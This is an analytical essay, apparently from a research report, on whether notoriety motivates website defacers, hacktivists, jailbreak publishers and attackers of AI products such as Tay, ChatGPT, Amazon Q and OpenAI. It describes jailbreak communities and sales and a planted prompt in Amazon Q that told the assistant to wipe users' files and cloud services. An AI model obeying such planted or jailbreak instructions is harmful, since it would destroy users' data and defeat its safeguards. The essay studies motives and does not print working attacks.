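An archive discourages false claims by checking them. After removing duplicates, Vu and colleagues judged 13% of reports invalid, and nearly half of all defacers had filed at least one invalid report. The share was 29% at OwnzYou, which had no staff checks or automatic filter, and under 5% at the three archives that use software to look for a hacker's signature. Some defacers try to fool the software by leaving a comment that says "Hacked by Me" on somebody's blog, or by typing the phrase into a site's search box so that it appears on the results page. An invalid report isn't always a lie, because the page may have lacked anything the researchers recognised as a signature. But the pattern matches the model, in which people make more false claims when others are more likely to believe them.

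Hacktivists who announce their attacks on Telegram face no such check. *From Protest to Power Plant* (2025), a history of hacktivism, notes that many of these groups' claims remain unverified or exaggerated, though some attacks on physical equipment have succeeded. In September 2025, the pro-Russian group TwoNet claimed to have disrupted a Dutch water facility, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The facility was a decoy that the security company Forescout had built to look like a water plant's control system, and Forescout recorded everything the intruder did there. Over about a day, the intruder put "HACKED BY BARLATI" and a swear word on the login page, changed the plant's settings and switched off its alarms.

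TwoNet probably didn't invent its claim, since somebody did get in and would have caused trouble at a real plant. But nobody in the group seems to have checked what they had broken into before boasting about it, which is the haste the model predicts. The decoy is also poor evidence of how common boasting is. Forescout says named groups rarely claim attacks on its decoys, and that the same system routinely records tampering that nobody claims. In February 2025, for instance, somebody using Iranian network addresses spent several days probing its industrial controllers by hand.

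TwoNet's other activity suggests that money was also involved. The group opened a new Telegram channel on 14 September, and Forescout lists eight claims it made over the following week. In one, TwoNet said it had broken into more than 1,000 cameras and the heating and ventilation system of an Italian regional council. The council replied that the cameras were not in government buildings and denied the rest. The channel also advertised ransomware for $830 plus half of each ransom, access to control systems in Poland, and hacking for hire. Looking dangerous helps sell such services, so the claims may have been advertising. TwoNet announced on 30 September that it was shutting down.

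Lapsus$, by contrast, carried out real intrusions that did serious damage. The group, which included several teenagers, broke into large technology companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia in 2021 and 2022, and let its Telegram followers vote on whose stolen data to release next. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in a 2023 review that the group seemed to act at various times for notoriety, money or amusement. Zone-H's form would have allowed it to choose only one of these motives. Publicity may also have helped the group extort money, so less coverage might have reduced its income as well as its fame.

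### When an archive closed

Attrition.org's volunteers began copying defaced web pages in January 1999 and eventually collected about 15,000. They had mixed feelings about the defacers who supplied this material, and their rules included an early form of publicity denial. "We will not help you use us as a glory board," they wrote. If a defacer's aim was to appear on the site as often as possible, the volunteers might leave the defacements off the public list while still counting them in their statistics.

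They stopped on 21 May 2001 because they were exhausted, not to deprive defacers of glory. Their notice *Evolution* (2001) explained that what had started as a hobby was now "a thankless chore". Some days brought more than 100 defaced sites, over three times the total for 1995 and 1996 combined, and keeping up could take four or five hours without a break. Both defacers and their victims abused them, and attackers had knocked their site offline more than once.

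The London security company mi2g, whose figures appeared in Insurance Times, recorded a fall in defacements from 3,853 in May 2001 to 815 in September. It suggested that new laws linking hacking to terrorism had frightened hackers off, but the American bill it meant reached Congress only on 19 September and so can explain little of that month's total. The closure of a major archive four months earlier fits the timing better, and the payoff model predicts such a fall. But the closure is a poor test of the model for several reasons.

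Some decline from April and May was likely anyway, because a US spy plane had made an emergency landing in China on 1 April and the press was reporting a "cyberwar" between American and Chinese hackers. mi2g's annual total rose from 7,629 in 2000 to 30,388 in 2001, and Alldas's rose from 4,393 to 22,379. Alldas's total grew partly because the archive became better known after Attrition stopped, though Ostergren attributed much of the increase to new internet users in Brazil.

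Attrition's closure also didn't remove the reward, because its volunteers started passing the reports they received to Alldas, where defacers could still get credit. The archives are both the reward and the main way of counting defacements, so if one closes and nothing replaces it, the recorded number will fall whether or not anyone has stopped defacing sites.

Some people at the time thought that denying hackers credit for attacking particular targets would send them elsewhere. A Wired article that circulated on the mailing list InfoSec News quoted a hacker called Taltos, who believed the US military was working on the theory that defacers who got no glory from its sites would move on to sites that Alldas could copy. That would help the military by displacing attacks onto others. The subscriber who commented on the article thought the theory might often be true but strongly doubted that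 Taltos was a genuine hacker, so this is thin evidence.

Safemode also stopped covering defacements around the end of 2001, and Alldas closed its original site in mid-February 2002, citing "total burnout and frustration". According to InfoSec News' *The hacking mirror crack'd* (2002), hackers' persistent demands for recognition were part of the burden. Some of the Alldas team carried on at a new address, and Zone-H opened in March, so defacers never went long without somewhere to report. By 2022 there were at least five active archives.

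Attrition closed most of its old collection to the public in 2010 and reopened it in 2021. *Web Page Defacement Mirror Re-Opened* (2021) explains that reporters still wanted it for research and that some of the original defacers wanted to look back at their work.

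## Why do people publish jailbreaks?

Companies try to block the jailbreaks they find out about, so anyone who only wants forbidden answers from a chatbot is better off keeping a working jailbreak secret. Yet hundreds of people posted theirs in 2023 alone. Curiosity and fun may explain why people try to jailbreak chatbots, but they don't fully explain why people publish their methods.

### What jailbreakers told interviewers

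The most detailed evidence on motive comes from the 28 interviews that Inie and colleagues held in December 2022 and January 2023. "Popularity" was one of the 265 labels they attached to passages from the interviews, but it didn't become a heading in the final analysis, which divides motives into intrinsic ones (enjoying the activity itself) and extrinsic ones (wanting some reward for it). Curiosity, fun and concern about harm count as intrinsic, while professional advancement and social credit count as extrinsic.

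The researchers avoided exact counts because they wanted to map the range of motives, not measure how common each one was. But they defined "most" as more than 14 of the 28 people and "many" as 7 to 13. So between a quarter and just under half of the group acknowledged that social credit mattered to them, while more than half had mainly intrinsic motives. It is unknown how many of them would have stopped posting without social credit.

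Recruiting the most active posters probably inflated this share, since they are likely to enjoy an audience more than jailbreakers in general do. Even so, fun and curiosity came first. But interviewees may have played down a wish for applause, since hackers tend to look down on anyone who seeks it too openly. One interviewee also helped the researchers label the transcripts, which may have made the analysis slightly more favorable to jailbreakers.

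For some people, fun and credit are hard to separate. A former improvisational comedian told the interviewers, speaking of his jailbreaks, that "publishing them and then seeing the response" was a kind of play. If nobody had responded, he would have lost some of the enjoyment as well as the credit, so in the payoff model, denying publicity in such cases achieves more than it appears to. A few others treated the models as a medium for art. *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics* (2026) also discusses jailbreaks as a creative practice. Artists usually want an audience too, but most people wouldn't call that notoriety-seeking unless the artists aimed to shock.

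Most of the amateurs estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, but occasionally up to a day if they planned to write an article or blog post about it. Writing for readers could therefore take longer than the jailbreak, and somebody who was only curious would have no reason to do that extra work.

Interviewees generally refused to take credit for other people's ideas. The man who had collected jailbreaks for general readers pointed out that his screenshots showed each author's icon and initials. People only bother with rules about who deserves credit if they value it, so this behavior is not a sign of indifference to credit. Scientists have similar rules about citation, and they care about their reputations.

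### Most people who try don't publish

Some ordinary chatbot users also try to jailbreak them. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults in June and July 2024. They screened 3,270 people, 36% of whom used a chatbot at least once a week, and included 906 of these regular users in the main survey. Of these, 231 (25%) had tried at least once to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give.

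| Reason for trying | People | Share of all 906 | Share of the 231 who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| To explore what the chatbot could do or where its limits were | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| To get the information they wanted | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

People could choose more than one reason, and nearly half did: 65 chose two and 38 chose all three.

The list of motives didn't include recognition, so none of them chose it. Two people chose "other", the only remaining option. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the second thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert began with two possible motives and added a third, exploring limits, after volunteers who tested the questionnaire suggested it. Anyone who wanted to impress friends could have written that in, but people rarely write in an answer when a nearly true one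 is listed. Zone-H's form has the same problem.

Grosse and Ebert also asked only about trying to get past a refusal, not whether people succeeded or told anybody. Their definition covers someone who rewords a question about a medical symptom until the chatbot answers it, and they doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what people described.

The survey still gives a sense of how common the behavior is. If its proportions hold nationally, about one British adult in eleven, or several million people, both used a chatbot every week and had tried to get past a refusal. Even if only a small fraction of them succeeded, far fewer people post jailbreaks, so most of those who try must be content without an audience.

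### Who posted, and how often

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, the chat service Discord and several prompt-sharing websites, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. The prompts date from the early years of the hobby and mostly targeted ChatGPT. Models and safeguards have changed a great deal since.

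At least 803 accounts had posted a jailbreak, and 632 of them had done so only once, so most posters either weren't building a reputation or didn't get far with it. Some people might also have used several accounts, or given up after nobody noticed their first post. Giving up would fit a wish for attention well, since people tend to stop when they aren't rewarded.

Most jailbreaks went almost unnoticed. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 clusters, which they call communities, although these are groups of texts, not people. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small clusters over 42 days, while the larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. They think the larger clusters may have spread more widely and lasted longer because a prompt that works encourages others to share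 it and write variations. They also found that comments under jailbreak posts were often about whether the prompt worked. On these forums, usefulness seems to have mattered at least as much as showmanship.

Only 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with about nine prompts each. The most active account belonged to a Discord user who refined and shared 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023. These users are the most likely to have been seeking notoriety, or at least a reputation among their peers, because they posted under one name long enough to earn one. But the data would look the same if they had simply enjoyed the puzzle.

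Jailbreakers posted fewer than two jailbreaks per account, while defacers in Trend Micro's study averaged about 125 reports each. But a new jailbreak takes some thought, so the gap may be due more to the effort required than to how much each group wants credit.

Some Discord users asked others not to spread their prompts to public platforms because they wanted to avoid detection. The prompts in one cluster took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. These users hid their jailbreaks from the company but still shared them with a few peers, perhaps to gain a reputation among them or to get help improving the prompts. They clearly didn't want public attention, because they would have lost a working jailbreak.

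### A scoreboard for prompts

JailbreakChat was the closest thing jailbreakers had to a defacement archive. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), anyone could submit a prompt, which appeared on the site after brief vetting. Logged-in users voted prompts up if they worked and down if they didn't, and the site ranked them by upvotes minus downvotes.

Zone-H and JailbreakChat both checked submissions and displayed the accepted ones publicly, and a high ranking could please the submitter. Credit on Zone-H is permanent, but JailbreakChat users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt could fall in the ranking once the AI company had blocked it. A hobbyist who cared about rank would then have had a reason to keep writing new prompts.

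JailbreakChat also ranked prompts rather than people. Shen and colleagues counted the accounts that posted jailbreaks on two other prompt-sharing sites but recorded none for JailbreakChat, which suggests authors were hard to identify there. If so, someone who wanted to be known for a jailbreak would have done better to post it on Twitter first.

The site stopped adding prompts after May 2023, when it had 79. This is weak evidence of what happens to jailbreaking when a scoreboard closes, because people had plenty of other places to post. Reddit and Discord were already much larger outlets, and from September 2023 more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found each month came from websites such as FlowGPT.

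### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator (earlier, Pliny the Prompter). OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 that afternoon. Soon afterwards, the technology news site VentureBeat (2024) interviewed Pliny by direct message and published the full exchange.

Asked about motive, Pliny first said, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something". Each new jailbreak felt like liberating the AI and also like "a personal victory" over the companies' researchers and resources. This is close to what other hackers call challenge. Pliny also gave a motive that, unlike challenge, needs an audience. They hoped people would realise how little safeguards achieve and come to favour removing them, partly for transparency and partly to make a future conflict between humans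 and sentient AI less likely.

Pliny didn't mention wanting to be famous, but their conduct suggests that credit matters to them. The text of the GPT-4o prompt includes the name "Pliny", so anyone who copied the prompt also copied the signature. Website defacers sign pages in much the same way. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the page for a December 2025 podcast episode, a line known as the "Pliny divider" has since become so embedded in AI models that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages.

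Pliny may also have been boasting. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o jailbreak, but Pliny told the site that, to their knowledge, none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. Both could be true, depending on what Pliny meant by "fully".

Pliny stays anonymous, and Latent Space disguised its guests' voices for security. Credit goes to the pseudonym, as it does to a website defacer's handle, though it is harder to use outside the hobby. The pseudonym also offers some protection. Pliny told VentureBeat that a reasonable amount of legal concern was wise when there were no clear laws on jailbreaking.

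Money seems to have been a secondary motive for Pliny. In 2024 they did contract work that included some red teaming. Later, according to Latent Space, they turned down work for large companies and sat out a $30,000 bounty that Anthropic offered for breaking one of its defences. They complained of software bugs, faulty judging and shifting goals, and demanded that Anthropic publish the data. Giving up money in order to publish is one of the better signs of notoriety-seeking, but Pliny wanted everybody's data published, not only their own, which fits a belief in openness at least as well.

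The hobby has also brought Pliny company. Their Discord community began with a handful of Twitter friends who noticed Pliny's early posts, and they set one another challenges. By the end of 2025 it had 40,000 members, and Pliny also led a group of 28 hackers who vetted newcomers for skill and integrity. People who join such groups gain friends and teachers as well as admirers, so not all of the social rewards are fame.

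One famous jailbreaker can't represent everyone who does it as a hobby. Reporters interview Pliny because Pliny is well known, but they don't interview people who posted one jailbreak and then lost interest.

### Publishing in order to sell

Criminals also give jailbreaks away, although they seem to have the best reason to keep them to themselves. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a detailed tutorial for jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude Opus on a Russian-language forum, and another user replied at length to confirm that the methods worked. On 21 June, Trim returned to the forum with a commercial tool that relied on a jailbroken Claude to find weaknesses in websites automatically.

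Cato Networks, a security company that tracked Trim, saw this as a sign of a wider trend. The tutorial probably worked as advertising, whether or not Trim intended it to. Someone selling hacking tools on a criminal forum could easily be a cheat, but readers had already seen a free sample and someone vouching for it. Trim also offered free access to the first 50 testers. By publishing, Trim risked Anthropic reading the post and blocking the methods, which suggests that Trim either valued reputation more than keeping the methods working or only thought of the business later.

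Trim therefore needed credit about as much as any show-off does, because a tutorial that built somebody else's reputation would have sold nothing. Unlike a show-off, Trim could turn credit into income, so attention matters in the payoff model through M, the money. Trim needed only the forum's customers to notice, so a newspaper article would have been of little use, except perhaps as free publicity.

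Others have given jailbreaks away on criminal forums with no apparent product to sell. On 10 June 2026, a day after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, a Russian-speaking user of the forum ReHub claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and posted the complete material with an explanation and a demonstration. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a briefing by the security company ZeroFox dated 16 June, mentions no price. ZeroFox found people on Telegram offering jailbreaks for older Claude models but none for Fable 5. The free post apparently came before any sales, though the briefing does not confirm that the jailbreak worked.

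ZeroFox attributes such offers to criminals looking for new ways to attack victims. That is surely true of many buyers, but it explains less well why someone would give a jailbreak away. One forum user said that low-cost jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots. If prompts are cheap, being the first to share a free one may be worth more than selling it. The user might have wanted status among other criminals, future customers for something else, or both.

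Sellers and hobbyists now use some of the same platforms for different purposes. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures, says people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram. He says they use X for promotion, but calls this more his own interpretation than a finding from data. Readers on X may therefore need to know where a post's links lead to tell a hobbyist's boast from an advertisement.

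### What publication does for everybody else

People who publish jailbreaks often say that doing so helps others. That could be an excuse, but quite a lot of evidence supports the claim.

Other jailbreakers learn from published prompts. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed described group chats where somebody posts something strange and the others adopt the idea or use it to come up with their own. Even a company's red team relied on published prompts. One member said the team had started with methods from academic research, then gone "back to square one" and done what Twitter users had been doing for six months. This kind of learning depends on people posting, whether or not they become famous.

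Published jailbreaks also help defenders. Piet and colleagues built a test collection of 3,900 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat and the prompts that Shen's team had gathered, mixed them with ordinary requests, and trained a program to spot the jailbreaks. When they trained it only on the first month of data, it missed more and more as new prompts appeared. When they retrained it every week on its own judgements, the share it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%. Researchers can do this work only if people share their jailbreaks or a company opens its private records, and Piet and colleagues say the latter isn't feasible for privacy reasons.

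Publishing jailbreaks may also push companies to block them. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the largest clusters, which got forbidden answers from an early version of ChatGPT 69% of the time on average. On the version OpenAI released in November 2023, 39 of the 55 worked less than a tenth of the time. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. But OpenAI could have found the same prompts in its own users' conversations, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the people who posted them or to embarrassment.

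Posting jailbreaks can lead to jobs, which makes it harder to separate public service from self-interest. Inie and colleagues observed that a few prolific posters became a resource for AI developers who urgently needed testers. Their interviewees included a penetration tester (somebody paid to break into systems) and a staff prompt engineer, but also a man who kept the inventory at a weed farm. For someone without the usual credentials, public jailbreaks may be the only evidence of skill they can show an employer. Another interviewee, who worked in natural language processing, felt he had to understand these models to have a chance of staying employed. People in either position have a career reason to get noticed, even if they don't need to be famous.

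Sharing a technique can also spread harm. One interviewee explained prompt injection to a person who had shown him a website that generated illustrated stories for children. That person then attacked the site, and it began producing pictures of people having their heads cut off. Only one interviewee recalled being criticised for posting, and only once, by somebody who thought that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into a craze. Because the community rarely criticises publication, people can gain credit for posting jailbreaks with little risk of disapproval.

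### How much notoriety explains

Notoriety-seeking explains very little of why people try to jailbreak chatbots. Millions have probably tried, and hardly any of them tell the public.

Wanting credit explains more about why people publish jailbreaks than about why they make them. The interviews suggest that credit is one reason for perhaps a quarter to half of those who post openly. The top of that range is close to the share of defaced web pages on which Vu and colleagues found only self-promotion. Credit is probably the main reason for a much smaller share of jailbreakers, since most interviewees did it mainly out of interest or for enjoyment. Any exact figure would be a guess. Nobody asked the people in these studies whether they would have posted without a name attached, which is the question that would help most.

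Notoriety probably motivates a larger share of the few people who keep posting under one name for months than of those who post once. These regulars have a reputation to maintain, and they post disproportionately often. In 2023, the 28 regulars may have posted around 250 of the 1,405 jailbreaks. Sellers also need credit, but they use it to make money.

These estimates are based on the small scene of early 2023, which has since gained celebrities, a Discord server of 40,000 members and people selling tools. Newcomers might care more about fame or more about money, because the scene now offers more of both. Inie and colleagues would have to repeat their interviews to find out, and the sellers probably wouldn't agree to be interviewed.

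Most of the credit in these accounts comes from peers. The Discord users who asked for secrecy wanted no press coverage, and the people who voted on JailbreakChat wanted to know whether a prompt worked. Pliny is an exception, since an interview with a news site could bring Pliny's views on safeguards to people who had never heard of Discord. Most of the others had no press audience to lose if newspapers ignored jailbreaks.

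## Are well-known AI products attacked because they are well known?

Most defacers went for quantity, which gave little support to the prediction that attention-seekers prefer famous targets. AI products could be different. Only a handful are widely known, and anyone with a browser can reach them, so someone who wants a headline can easily find a famous target.

| Target | Who claimed it | Audience | What else the attacker gained | Harm |
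|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Anonymous users, many from 4chan | Each other and Twitter | Fun | Racist posts in public |
| Chatbots of a car dealer and a delivery company, 2023–24 | One named person each | X (formerly Twitter) | A joke, or revenge for bad service | Embarrassment |
| ChatGPT, November 2023 | Anonymous Sudan | Telegram followers, the press, OpenAI | Advertising for its paid attacks | Outages over about three days |
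| OpenAI logins, February 2025 | A seller on a criminal forum | Buyers | Money, if anyone paid | Little new |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An unnamed intruder | Amazon and the press | Nothing known | None found |
| OpenAI's internal code, July 2026 | Hacktron, a security firm | The press and customers | $6,500, then work with OpenAI | None reported |

### Pranks on chatbots

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours users had got it to praise Hitler and insult women, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, apologised two days later and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

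Most of Tay's attackers got no personal credit because posts on 4chan are anonymous, but they could still enjoy watching the joke succeed. Newspapers would not have reduced that reward by leaving out attackers' names. They could have reduced it only by not covering Tay, which was hardly possible once a Microsoft product was posting Nazi slogans.

In his apology, Lee said that some 40 million people in China were using and enjoying another Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce. A large number of users is evidently not enough to provoke this kind of attack. The comparison is loose, because China's internet is heavily censored. But Tay also published its replies where everyone could read them, which made it unusually attractive to pranksters.

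Two later pranks involved little-known chatbots. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell him a large SUV for one dollar. His post about it got more than 20 million views. The dealer did not honor the sale and withdrew the chatbot. A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, got no help tracing a parcel from the chatbot of the delivery company DPD, so he had it swear at him and write a poem about how useless DPD was. His screenshots got about 800,000 views in a day. DPD blamed an update and switched off the AI part of the service.

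These cases don't fit the prediction that attacking an obscure chatbot brings little attention. The familiar brands must have helped, but the joke was that a respectable company's assistant would say something ridiculous, and that also works with a small company's assistant. Beauchamp had a missing parcel and doesn't seem to have chosen his target for its fame. On the other hand, people have presumably played the same trick on many other company chatbots and received little attention, and nobody has written about those attempts.

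### The outages at ChatGPT

Anonymous Sudan, a hacktivist group that appeared in January 2023, specialised in DDoS attacks. Krebs on Security (2024) lists some of the group's best-known victims in 2023: Microsoft's cloud services in June, PayPal in July, Twitter in August and OpenAI in November.

At its first developer event, on Monday 6 November 2023, OpenAI unveiled a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, and said that ChatGPT had passed 100 million weekly users, according to *ChatGPT*, from the security news site Dark Reading. *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that the attacks began the next day and service returned to normal on Thursday. The worst failure lasted about 90 minutes on Wednesday morning, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

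A DDoS attacker has no signature to point to, so getting credit depends on other people believing the claim. OpenAI at first blamed its service problems on exceptionally high demand. That explanation would have suited a thief, who benefits from going unnoticed, but it infuriated Anonymous Sudan. The group told OpenAI on Telegram to learn from Microsoft, which it said it had attacked "until they admit it's our attack by force", according to the news site Cyber Daily. OpenAI then confirmed that it had suffered a DDoS attack, without saying who was responsible.

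The group's other conduct also suggests that it wanted attention. It posted links to pages where followers could check that a site was down, and shared news articles about itself, according to an account the security company CrowdStrike gave after the brothers behind the group were indicted. In September 2023 the group attacked Telegram after Telegram suspended its account, according to Paganini, who runs the blog Security Affairs. That attack was partly revenge for losing an audience.

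The group gave political reasons for attacking ChatGPT. It accused OpenAI of cooperating with Israel and the chatbot of bias against Palestinians. Security Affairs' *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services* also lists among the group's reasons that OpenAI is American, "and we still are targeting any American company". That last reason applies to several million other businesses. Politics can explain why the group wanted an American victim a month after the war in Gaza began, but it doesn't explain very well why the group chose the most talked-about product in the country that week.

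Money could explain the attack on ChatGPT. Anonymous Sudan sold its attacks for $100 a day, $600 a week or $1,700 a month, according to The Record's *Sudanese brothers charged for ‘Anonymous Sudan’ attacks targeting critical infrastructure* (2024). It also demanded $1 million from Microsoft to stop an attack. When the group claimed the ChatGPT outage, it said it had used the "SkyNet" botnet. Cloudflare's *Inside LameDuck* (2024) lists "SkyNet" as one of several names for the group's own attack tool, which more than 100 customers may have paid for. So in claiming responsibility, the group also named its product, and taking down a service as well known as ChatGPT was very good advertising for it.

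In October 2024 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, 22, and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, 27, who had been in custody since March. Before then some observers had taken the group for a Russian front, and *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* had linked the outage to the Kremlin. CrowdStrike considers the indictment strong evidence against that theory, while Cloudflare thinks some Russian involvement is still possible. The younger brother is accused of both choosing the targets and running the social media accounts where the group boasted about its attacks.

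Although the brothers have been identified, sources disagree about their motive. Candid.Technology's *U.S. charges two brothers for running Anonymous Sudan hackers* reported that prosecutors called the crimes ideologically motivated. CrowdStrike, which worked with the Justice Department on the case, concluded that the brothers mainly wanted notoriety and often used politics and religion as cover. Cloudflare, one of the group's targets, describes a mixture of politics, profit and reputation. CrowdStrike's explanation seems the most convincing for the attacks on big technology companies, but a reputation also has commercial value, so it is hard to say whether the brothers wanted notoriety for its own sake or as marketing.

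The attack on ChatGPT was one of the group's less harmful ones. Prosecutors say that its attack on the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles closed the emergency department to incoming patients for about eight hours, and that the group did more than $10 million of damage in total to American victims.

### The prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q is an AI assistant that helps programmers write and run code. In July 2025 somebody slipped a prompt into the public code of its add-on for a popular code editor, and Amazon shipped it in a release on 17 July. The prompt instructed the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their files and services in Amazon's cloud. The add-on had been installed more than 900,000 times. Amazon said that a formatting error had kept the instructions from running and that no customer had lost anything.

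By the time the intruder took the story to the technology news site 404 Media, Amazon had withdrawn the release without announcing why. The intruder said the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", and that the prompt was deliberately defective and meant as a warning, to see whether the company would own up in public.

Amazon and the intruder agree that the prompt didn't work, but outsiders can't tell whether it was designed to fail or was a failed act of sabotage. The intruder's stated motive, to embarrass Amazon, is a little easier to assess. A private report would have got the weakness fixed and might have earned some thanks, but it would not have embarrassed Amazon. Embarrassing Amazon required public attention but not personal credit, and the intruder stayed anonymous. This looks more like a protest than a bid for fame, though the taunting message to a journalist suggests the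 intruder wanted some applause.

Amazon Q was also far from the most famous AI product of 2025. Amazon's name probably made the stunt worth reporting, and the product's million installations made it frightening. The accident that let the intruder in may have mattered more than either, because an attacker who finds a way in by chance doesn't choose the target.

### Hacktron and OpenAI

On 25 July 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the small Indian security company Hacktron, got into OpenAI's internal code with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They had started from OpenAI's public help forum less than 72 hours earlier. Their post *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they proposed one harmless change to the code as proof, avoided learning anything sensitive, and stopped. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after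 their first report.

Most of the details come from Hacktron. OpenAI has not publicly described the weakness in its login system, as The Hacker News noted. But OpenAI paid a bounty for the finding, so there is little doubt that the break-in happened.

It is less clear whether the break-in was forbidden. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded testing of the forum, and the company said that its award recognised the flaw in its own system, "not the actions against Discourse", the software that runs the forum. Hacktron then followed coordinated disclosure closely. It reported the flaws within hours, waited for the fixes, and published on 13 September, 50 days after the break-in. The wait does not seem to have reduced the attention it received. CBS News published *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) within days of the post and *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic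 model* (2026) on 22 September.

The researchers sent OpenAI their first report in the morning and went into the employee's account in the afternoon to demonstrate the practical impact. Bounty hunters have a good reason to do this, since companies may dismiss a weakness that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Going into the account also made it possible to call the post "Hacking OpenAI".

The choice of title is better evidence about the role of fame than the choice of target. One of the two flaws was in an image-processing library that many other companies use, and Hacktron says it also traced the library through Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, says the bug exposed dozens of major online services. For most people who run a website, that wider exposure is more important news than the break-in at OpenAI. Hacktron gave the wider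 investigation its own name and website, but its write-up of the break-in focused on OpenAI, as did the headlines.

The bounty was $6,500, which is not much for three specialists. The post also invites companies that might be affected to contact Hacktron for help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 6 November that it would work with the firm to test OpenAI's connections to outside services. If Hacktron wanted attention, it wanted it to win business, which it did. Hacktron says it had set out months earlier to look for weaknesses at leading AI companies, so it did choose famous targets on purpose, but those are also the companies where a weakness could do the most damage.

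### Claims that shrank

A famous name is useful even to someone who hasn't attacked anything. In February 2025 a user of the criminal forum BreachForums offered more than 20 million OpenAI logins for sale, and many news sites reported a possible breach. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that its systems had been compromised. The Israeli security company KELA checked a sample of 30 of the logins and found them in its own records of passwords that malware had stolen from people's computers. Some of the logins may well have worked, but thieves had taken them from individual customers over a long period, and the seller (or whoever supplied the seller) had apparently grouped them under OpenAI's name.

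In July 2023, Anonymous Sudan similarly claimed to have stolen the credentials of 30 million Microsoft customers. Microsoft said it had no evidence of this. Cloudflare also found that the group sometimes threatened attacks it didn't carry out, probably to get attention for its cause and make possible targets nervous.

Both false claims named a company with hundreds of millions of customers, which makes a figure like 20 or 30 million easy to believe. The same figure would have sounded absurd for an unknown start-up, and a believable one would have been too small to report. But famous companies also have press offices, and security firms quickly check claims about them, as KELA did within days. A lie about a famous company therefore reaches more people at first but is probably exposed sooner. That suits a liar who only needs a day of headlines, but not one who wants repeat buyers.

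### Explanations other than fame

Cloudflare gives three possible reasons for Anonymous Sudan's choice of targets: the victim offended the group's beliefs, had so many users that an attack would add to the group's notoriety, or was easy to take offline. Leaving politics aside, attackers may likewise choose AI products because they are easy to disrupt, or because the companies hold something valuable, rather than because the products are famous.

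When nobody claims an attack, the obvious explanation is that the attacker wanted something valuable. Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about new technology. The public found out more than a year later, when the *New York Times* reported it, according to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?* An intruder who wanted credit would probably have announced the breach. OpenAI was already well known by then, but its secrets would have been valuable even if it had not been.

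An attack on widely used, easily accessible software can reach a famous company even if it isn't the target. In a later campaign against a public library of software packages, attackers tainted packages that programmers everywhere use, infected the laptops of two OpenAI employees and stole login details. OpenAI said the attackers reached no customer data or production systems, but it had to replace the certificates used to verify several of its desktop programs. Nothing suggests that the attackers chose OpenAI, though the incident would appear in any list of attacks on AI companies.

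Ease may also explain why the ChatGPT outage came the day after a launch, though the timing looks like a bid for attention. Cloudflare found that Anonymous Sudan sometimes chose periods of high demand because attacks do the most damage then, and a product that has just attracted a rush of new users is already close to its limits. OpenAI's first explanation, that too many people were using ChatGPT, may also have been partly true.

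### How reporting distorts the list

These incidents are all known because somebody reported them, and reporters care about famous companies. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose attackers ignore fame and attack each of 10 famous AI products and 1,000 obscure ones five times a year. The famous products suffer 50 attacks and the obscure ones 5,000. If the press covers 40% of the first group and 0.1% of the second, it reports 20 attacks on famous products and 5 on obscure ones. Famous products would then seem to be attacked 400 times as often per product, although the true rates are equal.

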